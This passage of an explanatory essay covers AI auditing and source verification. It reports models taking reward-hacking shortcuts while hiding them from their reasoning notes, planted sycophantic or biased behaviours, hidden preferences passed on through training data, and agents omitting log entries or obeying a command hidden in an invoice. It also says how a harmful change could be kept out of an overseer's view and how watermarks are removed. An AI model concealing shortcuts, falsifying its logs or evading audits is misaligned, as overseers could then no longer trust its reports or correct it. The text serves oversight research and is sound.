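The agent's results varied widely around this average, depending on the behaviour. It reliably found flattery by chatting, since a model that flatters everyone will also flatter an auditor. It rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and would have seemed unchanged to everyone else. A technique from the Marks study exposed this behaviour by making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The invented users kept mentioning that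 they worked at Anthropic, so the agent made the same claim and saw the feedback change. With a version of this tool that tried many prompts, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models with this behaviour.

Another model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model. Those concepts included government and regulation, which gave the agent topics to ask about.

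A real auditor would probably succeed less often than these rates suggest, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably find more. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. If it never did, and every unsuccessful run ended with a clean report, a clean report after chatting would be only about 1.6 times as likely for a normal model as for one with a planted behaviour (1 / 0.645). After a search with the best tool, it would be about 2.4 times as likely.

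*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result for 163 medical models that researchers had deliberately trained to be biased by race, gender or age. An auditing agent with access only to the models' answers did much better on models whose answers often showed the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models with a gender bias, one of the auditing tools found less evidence of the bias in those that had kept more of their original chat quality. This correlation was weaker, at 0.40, and the pattern was not the same for every kind of bias.

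### A preference passed on through numbers

An overseer who reads a model's training data can still miss traits the model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this by telling a teacher model to love a particular animal, having it generate sequences of numbers, and training a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. They called this effect subliminal learning.

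In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a direct question could reveal a preference a model had picked up in training, but only under the right system prompt. They trained student models on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The data looked normal because it contained only three-digit numbers and the marks between them. Each student was trained with a short system prompt giving its name as Qwen or ChatGPT, or with no system prompt. The table shows how often each student's answers mentioned a wolf under each prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9 percent.

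| System prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student model in the last row had the same weights in every test, but it mentioned wolves almost every time when it was called ChatGPT and almost never when it was called Qwen. An auditor who tested it with a different prompt from the one its users saw would have missed the change.

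Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The table shows the size of addition that worked best in each case. The effect weakened with a much smaller or larger addition, and vanished when they trained all the weights. They couldn't produce it with dolphins, or in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. An overseer shouldn't expect most training on another model's output to pass on hidden preferences. The experiment is better evidence that, in testing, a model's answers under one name may be a poor guide to its answers under another.

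### When wording improves and conduct does not

In those experiments, researchers set out to plant something, whereas Google found a mismatch between a model's wording and its conduct in an existing training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before its answer. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

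Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while mentions of shortcuts in its notes fell by 61 percent. An overseer who read only the notes would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

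Mentions probably fell because training put pressure on the notes, since they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where training could not act on the notes. The experiment was small and not part of any released model, so it is only weak evidence of how Gemini 4 behaves. Reasoning notes aren't a persona, but stated values are part of one, and a developer could produce the same gap between what a model says and what it does by training on them. Training that rewards an assistant for saying it puts customers first will make it say so more often, but someone would have to examine the loans it recommends to find out whether fewer of them are bad.

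### The case for taking the persona seriously

Many researchers doubt the assumption made so far, that a developer can set manner and conduct separately. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its first training data, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on a few examples of bad conduct also affects which character the model plays. A person who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about other things, so a model that learns to give such advice may take on the rest of that character.

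There is good evidence that something like this happens. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a model's internals to find the cause. The feature that pushed the model most strongly towards misalignment also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in its training data. The researchers named it the "toxic persona".

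Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread follows a regular pattern. They trained five models on unsafe medical advice, in many runs with different settings, and measured how often each one then gave unsafe advice about medicine and about other subjects, such as home repairs. They converted each rate p into z, its position on a bell curve, so that 16 percent becomes −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The results then fell close to a straight line:

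z for home repairs = α + β × z for medicine

Here α sets the line's height and β sets its slope. One line fitted all five models well. A line fitted to only four models also gave useful, though much less exact, predictions for the fifth across pairs of subjects.

This is encouraging for an overseer. If the bank's assistant has learned to recommend unaffordable loans, it may also have begun to give worse advice about savings or insurance, and checking any of these could reveal the problem. Some changes would be hard to miss because they spread widely. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic (excessively agreeable) about legal questions, the models were about equally sycophantic about everything else the researchers tested.

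But how far the change spreads depends on which layers are trained, layers being the successive stages through which a model processes text. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only three neighbouring layers of each model. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. Suppose that in both cases a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time gives unsafe repair advice 20 percent of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 84 percent, the repair rate rises to about 42 percent with the steeper slope and 32 percent with the shallower one. Someone who wanted to confine a change to one subject could therefore train only the last three layers, and an overseer who checked other subjects would see less of the change.

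These experiments also measured the model's advice, not its tone. The persona account predicts that bad conduct will spread to other conduct, but the bank's customers would notice only if it also spread to the model's manner. Sometimes it does. Maiya and colleagues trained Llama to adopt the persona of a saboteur whose advice should seem helpful but mislead the user, and this made the model prefer to be more argumentative and less remorseful. But most of the PRISM-4 models gave too little evidence to an investigator who was looking for trouble. A careless change to a model is probably more likely to show in its manner than one that somebody has tried to confine.

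The persona account may also become less accurate as training methods change. The LessWrong version of the argument, *The persona selection model*, leaves open whether models will keep resembling characters this closely as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A model shaped mostly by task rewards might keep a friendly character for conversation while something else determined its conduct.

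### How much a change of manner should worry an overseer

A rough calculation shows how much an overseer could learn from whether an assistant's manner changes after an update. Suppose one in 20 updates makes the assistant's conduct worse, and that 30 percent of these harmful updates also noticeably change its manner, compared with 5 percent of harmless ones. A changed manner is then six times as likely after a harmful update as after a harmless one, and it raises the chance of harm from 5 to 24 percent. An unchanged manner lowers that chance only to 3.7 percent. These figures are guesses, but a changed manner remains the stronger evidence as long as most harmful updates leave the manner alone. Similarly, when voice clones are common, a failed voice match is stronger evidence than a successful one.

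A new manner is a reason to investigate, but a 24 percent chance of harm is far from proof. That figure also depends on how often harmless updates change the persona. If 20 percent of them do, because the marketing department often rewrites the prompt, the chance of harm after a change falls to about 7 percent. The overseer can ask the company to announce such rewrites, so that an unexplained change is stronger evidence of harm.

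Even if an assistant's manner hasn't changed, the overseer still has to examine its conduct directly after each update. Brennan and Cheong recommend scoring style and substance separately and repeating the same tests on every version. They also recommend asking each question twice, once neutrally and once under social pressure, because an assistant may give good advice until a user flatters it or pushes back. The overseer of the bank's assistant could ask about a loan that the customer can't afford, first as a cautious customer and then as an eager one who has already chosen a car. The overseer should run the test with the system prompt that real customers get, and compare the assistant's recommendation on the loan with last year's.

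## How to check a source without relying on style

A clerk who has received a request for money, or an overseer reading an AI system's log, can check the source in five steps:

1. Decide which question about identity matters.
2. Ask who could imitate the source and what it would cost them.
3. If the style matches, go on to a check anyway.
4. Choose a check that depends on something an imitator lacks, such as a phone or a secret key.
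5. Write down what is still unknown.

Checking a source starts with deciding what you need to know, because no single check can settle every question. Even with a perfect detector of AI writing, the clerk wouldn't know whether the director authorised the payment. An overseer who had proof of which model was running still wouldn't know whether its advice about loans was sound.

Copying a director's voice or an AI agent's manner is now easy. Stealing a director's phone is harder, and the effort grows with the number of victims, because a gang that can imitate 10,000 people from its office would still have to rob each of them to get their phones.

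People tend to skip checks when a message sounds right, which helps a good imitator. A company can avoid this by basing the decision to check on what the message requests. Every new account number needs a check, however familiar the message sounds. A mismatch in style is also only a reason to check, since the real director may sound different because of a cold or write differently with a new chatbot.

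### Phone calls and shared secrets

The clerk can phone the director on a number the company had before the request arrived. Someone who has only a clone of his voice can't answer that phone. She should read out the new account number and ask him to confirm it. If she only asks "Did you email me about an invoice?", he might honestly say yes while thinking of a different email.

Calling the director to check a message is useless if the clerk takes the number from that message. It also fails if a fraudster has persuaded the phone company to move the director's number to another SIM card. NIST restricts sending login codes over the phone network and advises services to look for a recent change of SIM or phone company before they send one. It doesn't allow services to send these codes by email. A clerk who replies to an email to ask whether it is real may be writing to the fraudster.

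A code word that the director and the clerk agreed on in person works even if the fraudster controls the phone line. But anyone who learns the word can use it, and every use gives an eavesdropper a chance to learn it. A printed list of codes that each work once stops eavesdroppers from reusing them, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who phones the director, pretends to be the clerk, asks for the next code and then reads it to the real clerk. Personal questions are weaker still, because someone who has read the director's mailbox may know the answers.

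### Signatures and device keys

A digital signature is harder to misuse because it is valid for only one message. The director has a private key, a long secret number, and everybody else can have the matching public key. His software combines the private key with the exact text to produce the signature, and the clerk's software uses the public key to check the signature against the text. If a fraudster changes one digit of the account number, the check fails. A fraudster could still resend a signed request, so each request needs its own serial number.

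For logins, the private key can stay inside a phone or a small security device. The website sends a random number, and the device signs it with the key. Under WebAuthn, a standard for such logins, the device uses a different key for each web address. A customer who lands on a convincing copy of a bank's website therefore can't give the fraudster a signature that works on the real one.

NIST calls a login phishing-resistant only if it protects people who haven't noticed that a site is fake. Passwords and hand-typed codes fail that test because the fake site can pass them on to the real one. NIST also accepts a face or fingerprint only together with a physical device, such as a phone. An attacker then needs both the device and a way to unlock the key on it, such as a copied fingerprint.

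Most failures of keys come from how people store, use or register them, and have little to do with the mathematics. A thief may copy a key from a badly protected computer, or malicious software may show the director one payment while he signs another. A fraudster may also get a new key registered in the director's name by telling the IT department that the director has a new phone. If the IT staff recognise the director by his voice, the key protects him no better than a voice check would.

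A valid digital signature shows that someone who controlled the key signed that exact message. The signer may not have written the message, since directors sign letters that assistants and chatbots draft, and the message may be false. A developer's signature on an AI model's files can show that nobody has changed them since, but a model with harmful dispositions can also have a valid signature. An overseer has to test the model's behaviour to find those dispositions.

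What triggers the signature also matters. The fraudulent invoice email that Hardy described came from the managing director's address. If the company's mail server had automatically signed everything from that address, the fraudulent email would have had a valid signature. A key that signs a payment only after the director has read the details and pressed a button would have given better protection.

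### Provenance records and watermarks

Photos and recordings often reach people who can't contact whoever made them, so some systems attach evidence of origin to the file. C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition, provides a signed record of which device or program made a file and any later edits. Claude attaches one to the image files it produces, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The record shows only that Claude made or processed the file, and a screenshot of the image doesn't include it.

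Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that a C2PA record can support high confidence if a secure system created and signed the file. An ordinary offline camera can't meet that standard without a protected area in its hardware. Linking the record to an invisible watermark also helps, because software can use the watermark to recover the record if someone removes it. Microsoft also warns that someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photo might make a trivial change to it with an AI tool so that it carried an AI mark.

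A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Google's SynthID has versions for images and text. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the image version, in which an encoder adds the watermark after the picture is generated and a decoder looks for it.

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID's. A language model often has several good choices for the next word, such as "grey" or "overcast" for the weather, and normally uses a random number to choose. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine the choice instead. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices match the key.

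A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose each choice is between two equally good words, and marked text always uses the word specified by the key. Unmarked text would agree with the key half the time. Five agreements out of five are therefore 32 times as likely in marked text as in unmarked text, and 20 out of 20 are about a million times as likely. If someone then replaces half of those 20 words without knowing the key, about 15 choices will still agree. That result is about 14 times as likely in marked text rewritten this way as in unmarked text.

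Real watermarks are subtler but have the same weaknesses. A complete rewrite removes Anthropic's mark, and the company acknowledges that the mark works poorly on short passages and on factual text or code, where the model has few free choices.

Even a clear mark shows only that Claude was probably involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry the mark because Claude tidied up a human draft. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for the mark to be detectable, whereas a translation carries the mark throughout. The mark contains nothing about the user, so the clerk couldn't use it to tell whether the director or a fraudster had asked Claude to write an email. She probably couldn't check for it anyway, because according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*,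 only selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and some businesses, can use the detector so far.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a human made something, because people can remove watermarks on purpose, for example to pass off an AI image as a photograph. *MarkNull* (2026) tested Google's image watermark on 20 pictures and found that it withstood one kind of attack but failed under stronger ones. The test was small, but *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes removal methods that leave the picture looking good.

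### Signed logs of what an AI system did

An overseer of an AI agent usually starts with its log. The agent's software can sign every entry and include in it a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short code computed from data, so if anyone alters an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The company that holds the signing key could still rewrite the whole log undetected, unless an outsider has kept a copy of an earlier hash.

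A signed log can pass every check and still be incomplete. Zhao (2026) gives an invented example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, in which such a log lists three emails with attachments that an agent sent outside the company. The mail gateway, which all such emails must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, or a person may have used the same account.

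The remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself revealed none, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. With only 28 cases, the outside log's true detection rate could be as low as about 90 percent, but the difference is still large.

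The agent's record of an approval needs the same caution. In another part of Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under an employee's name. The firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and includes a hash of the attachment, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate program that issues permissions, has none on record for this email. The email therefore broke the policy, though the employee may have meant to send it.

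*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agents' logs also cover rejected plans and the information that influenced each decision. These entries could help an overseer understand a bad decision, but they would still be the agent's own account.

### Attestation of the model

The signature on a log shows that the software held a certain key, but not which model was running, since somebody could have replaced the model and kept the key. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a signed log to a logbook that a plane's crew write themselves. Hardware attestation is closer to a flight recorder that the manufacturer has sealed.

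The chip contains a key from its manufacturer. As the system starts, the hardware takes a hash of the software and signs it. An outside verifier then compares the hash with the expected one. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that this shows what software is installed, but not what the machine goes on to compute. To cover a particular answer, the signed statement must include it. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) takes a hash of the model's weights at startup, then signs a statement that links this hash to the input, the system prompt and the output. The verifier supplies a random number each time, so the provider can't reuse an old statement.

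An overseer could then establish which model wrote one customer's loan advice, which a statistical audit of 20,000 other answers can't do. The overseer could also tell from the statement whether the system prompt had changed. If the weights and prompt are the ones the overseer tested last month, those test results are still relevant, although the statement wouldn't show that the advice was good.

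Sokolov tested the basic method on an emulated security chip. When the hash representing the model changed, the check reported a mismatch even though the action record still looked valid. It also rejected an old attestation and a forged outcome attached to a genuine attestation. The test used no real chip or model, so it shows only that the procedure can work.

Three tests have measured how much protected hardware reduces the throughput of real models, which is the amount of text the system produces per second. Cai and colleagues used Nvidia's H100 chip, as did *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) used the newer H200. All three used small Llama models.

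| Test | Chip | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | 15% with one request at a time, 3% with 64 |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 63% with the smallest batches, 35% with the largest |

If the hardware costs the same per hour, an 8 percent loss of speed makes each word about 9 percent more expensive, while a 63 percent loss makes it 2.7 times as expensive. The slowdown comes largely from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics chip. Schambach and colleagues used software tuned for speed, so this fixed encryption work may have taken up a larger share of the time. In the test by Cai and colleagues, the wait for the first word grew by only 6 to 11 milliseconds, too little for a customer to notice.

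Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the secrecy of its keys. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, which leaves it exposed to someone with physical access. Customers can use attestation only if their provider offers it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI systems in use and rated none adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

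Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the manufacturer. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider commits in advance to its weights and hidden prompts, then proves that a random sample of the computation behind each answer is consistent with them. Checking an 8-megabyte proof took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one for a tiny model took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

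At the default settings, Song's proof would catch a provider that sent a whole request to a cheaper model, but a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a proof that takes milliseconds rather than minutes. This proof relies on the statistical finding that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal activity.

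### An instruction from a company's own agent

Suppose a company's log contains an instruction to pay a new supplier, apparently from the company's purchasing agent, and the overseer wants to know whether the agent issued it. In the past, 98 percent of such instructions have been genuine (all figures here are illustrative), so the odds that this one is genuine start at 49 to 1.

The instruction is in the agent's usual style. The style test accepts 95 percent of the agent's genuine instructions (t = 0.95) and 90 percent of imitations (s = 0.9), because anyone can prompt a model to write like the agent. Assume that every false instruction is an imitation. Next, the overseer checks the signature. It is valid on 99 percent of genuine instructions and on 1 percent of false ones, for example because someone has stolen the key. Multiplying the odds by each likelihood ratio gives these results:

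| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the instruction is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | | 49 to 1 |
| The style matches | 0.95 / 0.9 = 1.06 | 52 to 1 |
| The style matches and the signature is valid | 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 for the signature | 5,100 to 1 |
| The style matches and the signature fails | 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.01 for the signature | 0.52 to 1 |

After the style match, the odds are still well below the 200 to 1 that the clerk needed before paying. The valid signature raises them far above that, to 5,100 to 1. If the clerk had ignored the style, the final odds would still have been 4,900 to 1.

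An instruction that matches the expected style but fails the signature check still has a 34 percent chance of being genuine. Out of 5,000 instructions, 4,900 would be genuine and 100 false. The style would match for 4,655 of the genuine ones and 90 of the false ones. Among those matches, the signature check would fail for about 47 genuine instructions and 89 false ones. The overseer should stop the payment and investigate, but does not yet have proof of fraud.

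After a valid signature, the most important figure is the share of false instructions that also have one, here 1 percent. If poor security raised it to 10 percent, the odds that the instruction was genuine would fall from 5,100 to 1 to about 510 to 1. A much better style test, which accepted only half of the imitations, would raise the odds from 5,100 to 1 to about 9,200 to 1, which wouldn't change the decision. After a failed signature, the most important figure is how often genuine signatures fail. If expired keys and software faults raised that from 1 to 5 percent, the chance that the instruction was genuine would rise from 34 to about 72 percent. A failed signature is therefore much stronger evidence of a false instruction when keys are kept up to date.

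The calculation also assumes that a key thief is no better at copying the agent's style than other imitators. A thief who got the key by breaking into the agent's server could probably run the agent too, and then the style would match every time. That would make the style match worthless, but the signature would still provide nearly all of the evidence.

Even at 5,100 to 1, the overseer knows only that the agent very probably issued the instruction. The signature and style would both be genuine even if the agent had followed a command that a fraudster hid in an invoice. So the overseer should also look for a record, outside the agent's control, that a person approved this amount for this account. If that record is missing because the server was down, the overseer should mark the approval "undecidable" and, as Zhao recommends, name the missing record. The overseer might write that the signature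 is valid, the approval record is lost, the model is not attested, and the behaviour was last tested in October.

### The costs of stronger checks

Signed records can expose people. C2PA signatures rely on certificates that identify the signer, which could be dangerous for someone filming police violence. Microsoft is working on ways to confirm that a file is authentic without revealing who signed it, and has released a prototype. Logs of an AI agent's emails may also contain customers' private details. Zhao suggests the second record should keep only what the overseer needs for the decision.

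Some people have no smartphone or reliable signal, and others share a phone with their family. NIST requires services to offer an alternative to biometrics and to codes sent by phone. It also advises public services to let several people register the same device. These alternatives need protection too, because a fraudster will choose whichever is easiest to pass.

People also lose their keys. NIST requires services to let a user cancel a lost device immediately. Copying the key to other devices through a cloud account keeps the user from being locked out, but gives a thief another place to steal it from. NIST doesn't allow such copies at its highest security level. A company that never copies its keys needs a spare device in a safe, or a way to confirm an employee's identity in person.

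Checks take time as well. If the director is on a long flight, a callback may delay a payment by half a day, and the supplier may charge for the delay. Frequent approval requests can also wear people down. NIST has stopped accepting a method in which users compared two codes and tapped to approve, because attackers could send requests until a tired user agreed. It makes sense to reserve strong checks for requests that could do serious harm, and to name a second person who can approve those requests when the director is away.

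### Where style is still useful

Old documents have no digital signatures, and their authors are no longer alive to confirm that they wrote them. If an archive catalogued a letter in 1950, a language model can't have written it, so an examiner has to consider only human forgers. The paper, the ink and the letter's history may help, but if the examiner has only a copy of the text, its style may be the best evidence left.

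Someone who writes an anonymous complaint may have a signing key but won't use it. If there is no reason to think someone is framing a colleague, a match in style can suggest whom to ask first, but it is still too weak to justify dismissing anyone.

A change in style can also give early warning that someone has taken over an account. In the purchasing agent example, a matching style raises the odds that an instruction is genuine only from 49:1 to 52:1, but a mismatch lowers them to about 25:1. Software can easily make that comparison on every message. If an employee's account starts sending emails in an unfamiliar style, the company can phone her before it pays anyone, even if the password and signature are valid.
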